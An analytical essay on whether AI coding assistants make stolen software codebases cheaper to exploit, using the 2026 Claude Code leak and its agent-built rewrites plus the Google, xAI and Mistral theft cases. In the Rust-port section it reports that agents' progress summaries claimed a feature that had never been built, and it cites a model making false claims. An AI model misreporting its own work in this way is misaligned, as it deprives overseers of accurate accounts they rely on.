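# Whether AI coding assistants lower the cost of exploiting stolen codebases

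## What a thief must do with stolen code

A codebase, or repository, is the full set of a software project's source files, usually with its tests, configuration and change history. Companies guard theirs as trade secrets. A stolen copy has usually been worth less than the code cost to write, because much of the knowledge needed to use a large program stays with the people who wrote it. Coding assistants, which are language-model tools that read and write code, may be changing that. They can explain an unfamiliar program, repair it and translate it into another programming language. A thief used to have to hire engineers for that work, and those engineers couldn't ask the original programmers for help.

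The question matters most for companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time. A finished model is a file of numbers called weights. The codebase produces these files, so a thief who can run it can keep making new models after a stolen one is out of date.

### What an AI developer's codebase contains

No frontier developer publishes its repository, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes code that is a reasonable substitute. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the code behind a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, small by frontier standards. The data-processing code filters raw text, removes duplicates and combines the sources in set proportions. One training package handles pretraining, in which the model learns to predict trillions of fragments of text, and another handles post-training,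 which teaches the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Evaluation code scores the trained model, and a separate tool checks whether test questions overlap with the training data. A commercial developer also needs serving code, which runs the finished model for customers and distributes their requests across many chips.

A company's internal code can be messy. *Reflections on OpenAI*, by an engineer who left the company in 2025, describes one giant repository, mostly in Python, where libraries by Google veterans sat beside throwaway notebooks by new PhDs. The engineer had seen about half a dozen libraries for jobs like managing queues. Some tests took around thirty minutes on GPUs even when run in parallel, and the automated checks on the main branch broke often. This is one person's view, mostly from the product side, and the company will have changed since, but it gives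 an idea of what a thief would find. Without colleagues to ask, a thief would have to work out which queue library is current from the change history and from which files call which.

### Knowledge that is not in the files

That colleague's answer is tacit knowledge, know-how that people use but have not written down. Author-dependence is the degree to which code is useful only to people who can consult the people who wrote it.

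Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads, meaning the ability to explain why each part of a program is as it is, how it matches the outside world and how a new demand would fit in. One of his cases was a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. A second group set out to extend it for a different computer, with the annotated code, the design documents and the first group's advice. In several major cases the second group proposed patches that would have wrecked the design, even though the documents discussed the proper facilities at length. The first group spotted the trouble instantly. Other programmers later took over the compiler without that advice, and after about ten years the original structure was still visible, but the additions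 had made it useless. Naur concluded that a program dies when the team holding its theory breaks up, and that reviving it from documents alone is "strictly impossible". He thought a new team would do better to discard the code and solve the problem afresh, at the same or possibly lower cost.

On that definition a stolen codebase is dead, because the thief doesn't get its programmers. But Naur allowed that a dead program can keep running and producing useful results, and that problems arise only when someone changes it. His evidence is also thin, a couple of cases from his own experience or that of people he knew, and he was writing in 1985, before AI could read a program's documents.

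Whether a language model can learn a program's theory is disputed. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) notes that Naur's view, taken strictly, implies that the model cannot learn the theory and the programmer has to carry all of it. The paper then argues for the opposite view, that well-written prose can convey a program's theory. If so, a thief who also takes the design documents gets much more than one who takes only the code.

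*Knowledge as Code* (Monperrus, 2026) puts more weight on the code itself, as a store of knowledge that exists outside any one mind and that a machine can check by running it. Much of the work coding agents do is running what Monperrus calls probes, small pieces of code written only to get an answer. In his corpus of 29,260 agent runs, one line of code in four was a probe. An agent that cannot ask the developer what a function returns can call the function and look. Running the code shows what it does, but an agent can learn which alternatives the developers tried and dropped only if somebody wrote them down.

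### The four jobs

Getting working value out of stolen code takes up to four jobs, and author-dependence weighs on them unequally.

A thief must first read the code to find out what it does, which parts are in use, and which contain the valuable technique. Some thieves can stop there. A rival laboratory that wants one technique for its own training system needs to understand it, but may never run the stolen program.

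To run the code, a thief must replace everything it depends on that the repository does not include, such as private packages, passwords, databases and cloud services. *Reflections on OpenAI* says that the company ran everything on Microsoft's Azure cloud, that the writer trusted only three of Azure's services, and that there was a strong bias towards building in-house. Code that depends on a particular cloud and on in-house systems will not start on a thief's machines until someone supplies substitutes. Failures at this stage are easy to notice because the program stops, and the error message usually points to the next thing to fix.

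Porting a program means translating it into another language, framework or hardware environment while keeping its behaviour. Here it means fitting the code to the thief's own chips and data, and it can go wrong without the thief noticing. Some of the information in a codebase is true only of the system on which it was measured. Monperrus gives the example of ATLAS, a linear algebra library that times many candidate routines during installation and builds itself from the fastest. Running the same timings on another machine produces a different library. A thief who copies settings that the owner tuned on its own cluster may get a system that runs slowly or gives slightly wrong results. To notice, the thief needs a correctness check, a test that shows quickly and reliably whether the changed code still does the right thing.

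Last, the thief must operate the system. For training code, this means keeping thousands of chips working on one run for weeks and judging from the run's metrics whether to continue.

### How a coding agent explores a repository

A coding agent is an assistant that can also run commands and work through many steps on its own. The model itself only produces text. A surrounding program runs the commands in that text and returns the output to the model, which then writes the next command. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes this cycle in its own agent as gathering context, acting and verifying. Asked to fix failing tests, the agent might run them, read the errors, find and open the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. It uses ordinary tools that programmers type by hand. *RepoMirage* (2026) sorts these into search commands, such as grep and find, and read commands, such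 as cat and head, which print all or part of a file. Agents do not need to read the whole repository. In a run reproduced in *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026), the agent chained these commands to extract only the lines it needed. This matters because a model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the window fills, Claude Code replaces earlier material with a summary, and detailed instructions from the start of the session may be lost.

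Models vary a good deal in how much they explore. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analysed 143,209 recorded runs. On a shared set of 110 Python tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 took 47.6 actions on average and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 12.8, and both read files more than twice as often as they changed them. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort increased its average from 24.2 actions to 43.4. However, *CrossSWE* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks span several repositories, found that longer runs did not consistently do better. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 tended to find the right place and start editing early, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash explored for longer and then alternated small changes with tests. Each task that Badertdinov and Golubev studied came with an isolated test environment, so someone had already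 got the code to run. Their measurements therefore make the agents look more useful to a thief than they would be.

### RAND on stolen know-how

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines what a thief would be after. It uses "algorithmic insights" for the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, and draws on a literature scan and on workshop sessions and interviews with 20 experts. An insight rarely exists in only one place. A training recipe may exist in code, in an internal document and in its developers' heads at the same time, and a thief can go after any of the three. Some insights can be explained in a few sentences over dinner, while others are training pipelines of tens of thousands of lines. A stolen repository matters most for the long ones, which nobody could pass on in conversation.

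The know-how can be valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold gain each year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued from a similar rate in his 2024 essay Situational Awareness that stealing the leading laboratories' algorithmic secrets would be worth having a computing cluster ten or more times larger. At a threefold gain a year, a tenfold advantage corresponds to a lead of about two years. His estimate extrapolates from a trend and assumes that the thief can use the secrets and that nobody else finds or publishes them in the meantime.

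According to RAND, a thief needs enough compute, data and engineering talent to carry out a stolen recipe. Thieves without these may find it hard to use, but they could sell it to someone better equipped or use it to close one particular gap. The RAND researchers say they do not try to quantify the effect of any theft, so their report gives no figure for the value of a stolen codebase or the talent needed to exploit one.

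Of the three ingredients, engineering talent is the one that assistants might replace. They cannot supply chips, and although they can help to clean and sort data, they cannot produce a proprietary collection. But talent is largely the ability to do the four jobs, and an agent that searches, runs and revises code is doing a version of at least the first three. Aschenbrenner guessed that only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the key implementation details of a given breakthrough. A thief with the code would be trying to use a good agent in place of those people.

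### The cost of exploitation

Exploitation cost is the labour, compute and time a thief spends to get working value from stolen code. How much assistants could lower it depends on how the work is divided among the jobs. In an example that uses invented numbers and counts only labour, reading the code takes 30 engineer-months, getting it to run takes 20, porting it takes 20 and operating it takes 30. Assistants cut the labour for the first three jobs to a fifth but don't change the labour for operating the code.

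| Job | No assistants | First three jobs five times cheaper | First three jobs free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 30 | 6 | 0 |
| Getting it to run | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Porting | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Operating | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Total (engineer-months)** | **100** | **44** | **30** |

The first three jobs account for 70% of the cost, so making them five times cheaper cuts the total by a little more than half. This follows from Amdahl's law in computer engineering. If a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times cheaper, the new cost is the old cost multiplied by (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*), here 100 × (0.3 + 0.7/5) = 44. However good the assistants become at the first three jobs, the total cannot fall below 30 until they also help with the fourth.

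A thief also has the option of not stealing. Rebuild cost is what the same party would spend to build an equivalent without the stolen code, and the thief's gain is the difference:

gain = rebuild cost − exploitation cost

Suppose that, without assistants, rebuilding a codebase takes 200 engineer-months and exploiting a stolen copy takes 100. Theft then saves 100 engineer-months. But assistants can write new code as well as explain existing code, and the port of Bun, a JavaScript tool, from the language Zig to Rust is one sign that rebuilding is getting easier. If rebuilding falls to 80 engineer-months and exploitation to 44, theft saves only 36, so it is less worthwhile on this measure even though exploiting the code takes less work. Theft would still save at least 100 engineer-months only if rebuilding took 144 or more.

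The subtraction doesn't show how many parties can profit from a theft, however. A group that can spare 50 engineer-months, for example, could do neither before assistants, when exploiting the stolen code took 100 and rebuilding it took 200. With assistants, the group can exploit the code in 44 but still can't rebuild it, which takes 80. The average thief's gain can therefore shrink while the number of parties able to profit from a theft grows, and a company worried about who might use its code should probably care more about that number.

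A training run needs the same chips whether the code behind it is stolen or original, so the cost of compute doesn't change what a thief gains by stealing the code. It still limits who can train a model with it. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of their 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million, based on a price of $2 per chip-hour, and frontier runs are far larger.

The rebuild cost is the least certain number in the formula. For ordinary software it is mostly the cost of writing the code, but for a training recipe it also includes the cost of finding out what works, including failed experiments. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported $5.6 million of compute for the final training run of its V3 model, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Assistants that write code faster reduce these research costs much less than the cost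 of writing code, unless they can also do the research.

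## The Claude Code leak of March 2026 and its overnight rewrite

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally released the source of Claude Code, its coding agent, and developers who already worked with coding assistants began reading and rewriting it in public. Their work is useful here because thieves rarely publish accounts of what they did with stolen code. Nobody had broken in, but like thieves, the people who copied the code had the files and couldn't ask the programmers about them.

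### How the code got out

Anthropic distributed Claude Code through npm, a public registry of software packages. Companies normally bundle such a program before publishing it, which packs the source files into a form that is very hard for people to read. A source map is a debugging file that links the bundled code back to the original. Version 2.1.88 included a 59.8-megabyte source map, according to Hindustan Times' *Claude Code leak explained*. The file pointed to a zip archive of the full source on Anthropic's cloud storage, Axios reported in *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). The archive held about 512,000 lines of TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, in roughly 1,900 files.

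Chaofan Shou, an intern at the startup Solayer Labs, had posted the discovery on X by 4:23 a.m. New York time on 31 March. Within hours, copies had spread across the code-sharing site GitHub. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the cause was "human error, not a security breach", and that the release exposed no customer data or credentials. An early version of Claude Code had leaked its source in a similar way in February 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*).

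Anthropic sent GitHub a US copyright takedown notice. GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories in response, including legitimate copies of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic took down thousands of GitHub repos* (2026). Anthropic then withdrew the notice for everything except one repository and 96 of its forks (linked copies on GitHub). Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Counters Massive Code Leak With 8,000 Copyright Takedowns* quotes a spokesperson explaining that the named repository belonged to the same network of forks as Anthropic's own. The notice could remove literal copies from GitHub, but it didn't cover the analyses and rewrites that developers were already publishing.

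### What the code does

The leaked program is a harness, which *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines as everything in an agent except the model. It gives the model its tools and controls which commands may run without asking the user and what stays in the context window. In *Claude Code Complete Source Code Leaked* (2026), Yufeng He, an engineer who builds AI agents, describes finding Claude Code's main loop in a file of 1,729 lines. The loop trims the conversation history before each call to the model and ends when the model makes no further tool calls.

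The leak did not include the weights of any Claude model, or the code and data that Anthropic uses to train them. A harness runs on a laptop while the provider's servers do the heavy computing. The case therefore offers little evidence about operating a system at scale, the last of a thief's four jobs. It is relevant to the other three, which are reading code, getting it to run and porting it.

### What readers learned from it

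Yufeng He published his analysis on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, on the day of the leak, under a title announcing that he had read all 510,000 lines. At that speed he would have covered about six lines a second for twenty-four hours without a break, so he must have skimmed or searched most of it. He doesn't mention help from an assistant. (An English version exists because somebody asked Kimi, a Chinese chatbot, to translate the post.)

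His findings are nonetheless specific. He had assumed that Claude Code handled long conversations by summarising the early messages. In the source he found four methods that run in order, each only if the earlier ones haven't freed enough space. The program can delete a whole message, such as a long search result of which the model needed three lines. It can make the server ignore part of the text it has stored. It can archive old turns as summaries that preserve which turn led to which conclusion. As a last resort, it has the model compress the whole history into one paragraph. He also found that the program starts running a tool while the model is still writing its reply, which hides some of the waiting time. Under RAND's distinction, these insights are the kind someone could pass on over dinner. A competent engineer who reads two paragraphs about them could build something similar without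 opening the archive.

The leaked files also contained some of the programmers' reasons. AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026), a post on a developer's blog, quotes a comment about automatic compression getting stuck. In 1,279 sessions it had failed more than 50 times in a row, which wasted about 250,000 calls to the model a day. The programmers fixed this with three lines of code that stop trying after three failures. A rival who copied the feature without seeing the source code would probably have had to discover the problem independently. Yufeng He found another comment recording that one version of an unreleased model made false claims 29–30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for an earlier version. Such comments contain part of what Naur called the theory of a program, and an AI assistant can read them as easily as a person can.

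The archive also didn't show how much each feature helped. Yufeng He found a switch that turns off several features at once, including the model's extended thinking, context compression and automatic memory, so that Anthropic can compare the product with and without them. He inferred that Anthropic probably had measurements to support each feature, but he reports no results from them.

The archive also revealed plans for the product. AkitaOnRails counted 44 feature flags, switches that hide functions from ordinary users, including one for an assistant that keeps working in the background. Ong and Vikati, in *Claude Code's Leak*, searched the source for outside vendors and found more than 120 companies. Searches like these are easy even without AI, but other parts of the code would be hard for anyone to read. AkitaOnRails describes a file of 5,594 lines, more than half of it a single function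 with twelve levels of nesting. According to the same post, Claude Code reads at most 2,000 lines of a file at once, so it would need at least three reads to get through this one.

Developers in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, published detailed analyses on Zhihu and the programming site Juejin, according to AI Central's newsletter post *Anthropic Goes Open Source*. One Zhihu article with millions of views concluded that Claude Code's advantage came from its harness.

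### Whether rivals used it

No company is known to have put the leaked code into a product. Barbaste and colleagues come closest to checking this by comparing the source code of several harnesses in editions of April and July 2026. Between those editions, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, adopted the exact names of Claude Code's hooks, which are commands that users set to run at particular points in the agent's work. Codex also added a tool for importing Claude Code sessions and settings, and OpenHands, an open-source agent, began to read Claude Code's plugin format. Users need to know the hook names to write hooks, so a rival could have copied all of this from the public documentation. The imitation is therefore weak evidence that anyone used the leak.

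A borrowed idea is much harder to trace. If a competitor had read about the four compression methods and written its own, nobody outside that company could tell. The clearest documented use is academic. Barbaste and colleagues based their account of Claude Code on a circulating snapshot of its source, while a parallel survey of thirteen agents left Claude Code out because its code was not published. Such a snapshot also becomes outdated. AI Central reported that Anthropic kept shipping updates about every two weeks after the leak.

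### The Python port

The most famous product of the leak is Claw Code, by the developer Sigrid Jin. In *Rewriting Project Claw Code* (2026), his account in the project's introductory README, Jin writes that he woke at 4 a.m. on 31 March to a phone full of messages, "ported the core features to Python from scratch", and published the result before sunrise. He directed the work through oh-my-codex, a layer on top of Codex that runs several agents in parallel and can keep them working in a loop with checks. The Python files appear in claw-code's commit log at 8:16 a.m. Pacific time, a little under seven hours after Shou's post.

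Later accounts made larger claims about the rewrite. In *Anthropic leaks source code for Claude Code again*, published in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, Shrivastava wrote that Jin had rebuilt the core architecture. *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*, on wshoffner.dev, described it as the "entire core" architecture. A reader of either would assume that a working Python version of Claude Code existed by the next morning.

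Jin described his Python version more modestly, as "not yet a complete one-to-one replacement", and acknowledged that less of it could run than of the original. He listed eight files and described the ones for commands and tools as "metadata", which here appears to mean lists of what the original contains. Another file, query_engine.py, prints a summary of the porting work, whereas the file of nearly the same name in Claude Code manages the user's session. The README gives instructions for printing summaries, listing modules, running tests and comparing the port with a local copy of the leaked archive. None of these sends a request to a model or edits a user's file. Jin also called the Python version "functional", which may be true in the sense that it ran, but by his description it was mostly an inventory of Claude Code.

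The comparison with the archive is a poor check of the port's correctness. Jin reported that the port had come much closer to the original in its top-level files, subsystem names, and lists of commands and tools, but a program can match the original in all of these and do nothing useful.

Jin called the result a clean-room rewrite, which means a new program written from a description of behaviour by people who haven't seen the original source. But he had studied the source, and his repository had earlier contained it. AkitaOnRails raised this objection and preferred the term "an inspired reimplementation". Whether such a rewrite is lawful is a separate question.

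Claw Code's fame rests largely on its stars, which are GitHub's bookmarks. By 2 April the blog AkitaOnRails had counted 142,829 stars and 101,510 forks, but it couldn't confirm the README's claim that no repository had ever reached 50,000 stars faster. *Claude's code* (2026), a University of Hong Kong notice, changed this claim about stars into one about downloads, calling Claw Code GitHub's "fastest-ever downloaded repository". A user can star or fork a project with one click and never run it, so these counts measure interest rather than use. Much of that interest came while the published code was still mainly a list.

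### The Rust version

The version in Rust, a compiled language known for speed and memory safety, is much more serious. According to a later claw-code README, another developer built it separately with a different agent tool, oh-my-opencode. A commit message from 22:44 UTC on 31 March, about fourteen hours after Shou's post, described the program as ready to copy and run. Three days later claw-code's *Parity Status* (2026), a progress report on the port, listed 48,599 lines of Rust, 292 commits and three authors. By then the program could read, write and search files, run commands and refuse actions the user hadn't allowed.

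The port had about a tenth as many lines as the original. Line counts in different languages aren't strictly comparable, but the progress report also lists what was missing. The port had one module of checks on shell commands, compared with Claude Code's eighteen. Its tools for background tasks and scheduling kept records in memory but didn't start a scheduler or any workers. The remaining work included matching the original's compression of long sessions and accurately counting tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. Compression and command handling are two of the parts that impressed Yufeng He. The agents had quickly produced the parts of a harness that many open-source projects also contain, but had made less progress on those that set Claude Code apart.

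To check the port, the developers wrote a stand-in for Anthropic's servers that returns fixed replies, and ran ten scripted scenarios against it. In one, the program has to read a file and pass the contents back; in another, it has to refuse to write a file. These tests show that the program handles a given reply correctly, but not whether it finishes real programming tasks as often as Claude Code does.

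The project's progress records were sometimes wrong. According to the opening of the progress report, a real implementation had replaced the stub (placeholder) for a tool called RemoteTrigger, but the report later lists RemoteTrigger as a stub. It also lists the improved command checks first as merged into the main program and later as still waiting. A feature claimed in an earlier session's summary had never been built, according to an 8 April commit note in a copy of the claw-code repository. An April README from claw-code described the project as maintained by agents, "not by human hands". Anyone exploiting stolen code this way would need someone able to catch such mistakes, and that person's time adds to the cost.

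The port also continued to rely on the leaked files. Claw-code's early description of its Rust code includes a component that extracts lists of tools and prompts from the original TypeScript. The developers did not need Anthropic's engineers, but they used Anthropic's source as their specification for at least part of the work.

### How well the rewrite performs

No independent test appears to have measured how many programming tasks Claw Code completes. The closest is claw-bench, an outside project that compares it with Claude Code on one machine. Claw Code started in 1.2 milliseconds against Claude Code's 86.4, took up 13 megabytes against 218, and used 4.1 megabytes of memory when idle against 191.5. The differences are large, but a program that does less also has less to load. Claw-bench includes experimental scripts for running standard task benchmarks but publishes no scores from them.

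The harness needs a model to work. According to *Claw Code*, the later README of the claw-code project, users must supply a paid key from Anthropic, OpenAI or another provider, so a person who copies the harness still depends on the company that made the model. Results also depend heavily on which model is used. On version 3.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, Claude Code completed 33.8% of tasks with Anthropic's Fable 5 and 5.1% with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

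Evidence for the Zhihu article's claim that the advantage lies in the harness is mixed. Terminal-Bench maintains its own harness, Terminus, which it keeps simple to provide a neutral basis for comparison. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, with both harnesses running Fable 5, Claude Code scored 83.1% and Terminus 2 scored 80.4%. Each score has a margin of about two points, so the gap could be chance. Barbaste and colleagues note that reported results for a harness of about 100 lines are in the same range as those for systems a thousand times larger, although each system's developers reported their own scores, with different models and on different dates.

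*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), which doesn't test Claw Code despite its name, points the other way. It compared several general-purpose harnesses on repairing faults in real projects. Changing the harness under a fixed model moved the success rate by 27.4 percentage points, almost as much as the 29.4 points from changing the model. One harness's success rate rose from 19.1% to 73.4% with the same model after the researchers replaced a minimal adapter, the code connecting the harness to the test environment, with a complete one. These results can be consistent with each other, because a good model performs poorly in a badly connected harness, while a simple harness that works properly gets most of the available performance. A decent harness is therefore available without a leak, and Claude Code's source seems to add little, at least for completing tasks.

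### How far the case tests author-dependence

There is fairly strong evidence that outsiders could understand the leaked code quickly. Within a day, people with no access to Anthropic's engineers had worked out how the main loop, the memory system and the compression worked, and had found unannounced features. It is less clear how much they owed to assistants, since several were experienced engineers who would have managed a good deal by hand. The AkitaOnRails post was started in Claude Code and finished in Codex, but it doesn't describe how much of the reading those tools did.

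The evidence on porting is weaker, partly because Jin, who did the port, already had much of the relevant know-how. The Wall Street Journal, in a passage that his README reproduces, reported that he had used 25 billion Claude Code tokens in the previous year. He had also been studying how harnesses work. He knew how the program behaved and what users wanted from it, which is a good part of what Naur meant by a theory. His agents saved him labour, but a novice with the same tools might have got a similar inventory without knowing what was missing from it.

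The program was also unusually easy to copy. Anyone could install the official version and watch what it did, and Codex and several other harnesses were open source, so the agents had worked examples. Mistakes tend to show quickly because a broken tool call fails in front of the user. A thief with a frontier developer's training code would have none of these advantages, since there is no public copy to compare against and an error may only appear as a slightly worse model after weeks of computing.

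Nobody tested how much the stolen files helped by having the same people and agents attempt the same port without them. Barbaste and colleagues end their study with a working harness of 90 lines that anyone can extend, so the basic parts were already easy to rebuild. Jin and the other developers could perhaps have produced something close to the Rust version of 3 April from public sources alone. If so, the leak mainly gave them Claude Code's particular design choices and an enormous audience.

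## Thefts from Google, xAI and Mistral and what is known of their use

Unlike the developers who rewrote Claude Code, thieves have good reason to hide, so most public information about them comes from trials, lawsuits and their own advertisements. Three cases since 2022 involve AI companies. An engineer copied documents about Google's supercomputers, another engineer allegedly told OpenAI about xAI's training methods, and a criminal group offered many of Mistral's repositories for sale. There is no public evidence that anyone built a working system from any of this material.

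### Google's supercomputer documents

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the systems that join thousands of AI chips into one machine. From May 2022 he copied text and screenshots from the company's intranet into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, copied over roughly a year. Prosecutors claimed that 2,425 of these pages contained trade secrets. Those pages covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on other companies' chips, and a custom network card, according to ITPro's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage*.

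As far as the trial reports show, Ding took descriptions of the system rather than its source code. But he had several years of experience on the team, which most thieves lack.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria left the theft convictions in place and on 1 September sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network,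 according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

His start-up, Zhisuan, didn't get far. The Wire China, a magazine that followed the trial closely, describes a company of four people, one of them part-time, that Ding incorporated in October 2023. It proposed to sell software that would run tens of thousands of chips as a single computer. A start-up incubator called MiraclePlus took a 7% stake, and by November Ding could name nine partners and prospective customers. Ding and a different partner had earlier tried to raise between $5 million and $8 million for a previous version of the project, but none of the three large investment firms they met invested. One of the firms, Sinovation Ventures, wanted more detail on the implementation before it could judge whether the plan was feasible.

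Prosecutors told the jury that Ding uploaded more Google documents when investors asked for more technical detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). They also alleged that the demonstration video in his MiraclePlus application showed him explaining technology that Google had built. If they were right, Ding used the stolen files mainly to look credible to investors.

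There is no sign that Ding used the files for engineering. The prosecution offered no evidence that he sent them to anyone or opened them after the upload, though he downloaded them to his own laptop in December 2023. Judge Chhabria found that Ding had never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his company, Zhisuan, off the ground, according to the defence memorandum summarised in MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted by Atkins (2026) in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding's lawyers say that Zhisuan is defunct. He had little time, though, since Google cut off his access less than three months after he incorporated the company.

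The experts at the trial disagreed about how useful the documents were. The government's witnesses said that they would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that had taken Google ten years. A defence expert, Steve Novak, found it very implausible that anyone could use them to replicate the system or even parts of it. Each side chose its own witnesses, but the two opinions are partly compatible. A large company with chips, engineers and a data centre could use Google's design notes to avoid a lot of trial and error, while a new company of four people would still not have a working system.

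Reading 14,000 pages at two minutes a page takes about 467 hours, or nearly twelve working weeks. A modern assistant could have searched and summarised them far faster, and it could have helped Ding write the detailed explanation that Sinovation wanted. However, he already understood a good part of the system, and money was a bigger obstacle. Assuming chips cost $10,000 each, the whole $8 million would have bought 800, compared with the tens of thousands in his pitch. He would have needed his partners to supply the rest.

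According to evidence from the trial, a recruiter helping Ding look for a job in China passed on a concern from one company's technical department. Google's infrastructure was "mainly self developed with a high degree of integration and maturity", so the department thought its employees might not adapt well elsewhere. A thief who has only the files faces the same difficulty in applying them to a different environment, and understands the original system less than a former employee does.

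### xAI's claims against Li and OpenAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has accused a former engineer, Xuechen Li, of taking its trade secrets. It sued Li, and in a separate case it sued OpenAI, which had been recruiting him. According to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis*, a law firm's page that includes commentary on the lawsuit, the case against OpenAI had narrowed by the end to a single event. Li had allegedly given a presentation to OpenAI's recruiters and engineers in which he disclosed techniques behind xAI's model Grok 4. They concerned post-training and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better answers.

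Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim in June 2026 and didn't allow xAI to amend it again. In her view, xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knew, or had reason to know, that it was hearing trade secrets. Nor had xAI plausibly alleged that OpenAI used the techniques. It alleged only that OpenAI received what Li presented, and passive receipt isn't enough under the federal trade-secrets law. The court also refused xAI's earlier request for a six-month pause to look for more evidence.

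The ruling doesn't settle whether Li disclosed anything, because the judge assumed for the sake of argument that he had. Use would probably be hard to prove anyway, since the techniques would end up inside a private training system.

If the allegation is true, coding assistants would still have made little difference, because OpenAI employs specialists in the same techniques and Li could have answered their questions in person. Techniques that fit into an interview presentation resemble those that RAND's researchers thought someone could explain over dinner. Hiring the author is an effective way for a rival that can recruit openly to overcome author-dependence, and it was possible long before coding assistants existed.

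### Mistral's repositories

Of the three thefts, the Mistral case is closest to the situation in which AI coding assistants would matter most, because the thieves were outsiders who took actual repositories and could not consult the code's authors.

In May 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in TanStack, a collection of free packages that programmers use to build user interfaces. The code collected passwords and access keys from the machines of developers who installed the packages. TeamPCP says it used keys from this campaign to get into the systems of the French AI developer Mistral. It then advertised about 450 repositories, some five gigabytes, on a criminal forum for $25,000. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* quotes the group's claim that the files included internal code for training, fine-tuning and running models.

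Mistral confirmed that the attackers had compromised a code management system but said they had reached none of its core repositories, hosted services, user data or research environments. Both accounts may be partly true. The file names published by the French technology site Clubic include "mistral-finetune-internal" and "mistral-inference-internal", as well as agents for finance and legal work and a folder that appears to concern a tender by the drug company Pfizer. Mistral already publishes packages called mistral-finetune and mistral-inference, so a buyer of the internal versions might be paying mostly for the differences. Mistral's spokesperson said that an extract the thieves handed over contained code for managing customers, subscriptions and billing. This fits the company's account, although the thieves might not have given away their most valuable code as a sample.

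TeamPCP threatened to release everything for free if it didn't find a buyer within a week. Neither a sale nor a free release is confirmed. On 17 September another listing appeared, titled "Selling mistral.ai Source Code", and Mistral denied any intrusion (Baba Aissa, 2026, *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*). The code on sale closely resembled the May material (Amir, 2026, *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*), so the second listing may be the same archive.

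### What the $25,000 price can tell

The price may not reflect the market value of an AI developer's code. It works out at about $56 a repository, and all of the repositories together would have cost less than two months of the roughly $14,000 monthly salary that a Beijing start-up offered Ding.

TeamPCP asked for $25,000 for the archive and said the price was negotiable. Unlike a completed sale, the advertisement doesn't show that even one buyer thought the archive was worth that much.

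Buyers also had good reasons to offer little, however useful the code was. They couldn't inspect all of it before paying or stop the seller from keeping a copy, and Mistral was saying publicly that the code wasn't important. Consider a buyer who would gain $1 million if the archive held a complete training system, and nothing otherwise. If they thought the chance of that was 2%, the archive would be worth $20,000 to them, which is below the asking price. The threat to publish lowered its value further, because anyone willing to wait a week might get the files for free. TeamPCP also invited Mistral to buy the archive, so part of the price was probably a ransom, which depends on how much the company wants to avoid embarrassment.

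The group also spent little on the theft. Its members told the site French Breaches that they had rushed to clone the repositories before Mistral noticed and revoked the keys, so they had probably not read much of what they were selling. The malware searched for the contents of password managers and for access keys to code-sharing sites and cloud services, and each working key can open another company's systems. The source code may be a by-product for a group like this, which can profit from the campaign even if nobody buys the code.

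The price should also be low if the code is valuable but expensive to exploit. A buyer should pay at most the gain defined earlier, rebuild cost minus exploitation cost, reduced for these risks. Cheaper exploitation should therefore raise the price of stolen code, unless rebuilding also gets cheaper. Testing this would require actual sale prices for similar code over several years. A single asking price from May 2026 isn't enough to separate the effect of assistants from other influences on the price.

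### No documented case of AI-assisted exploitation

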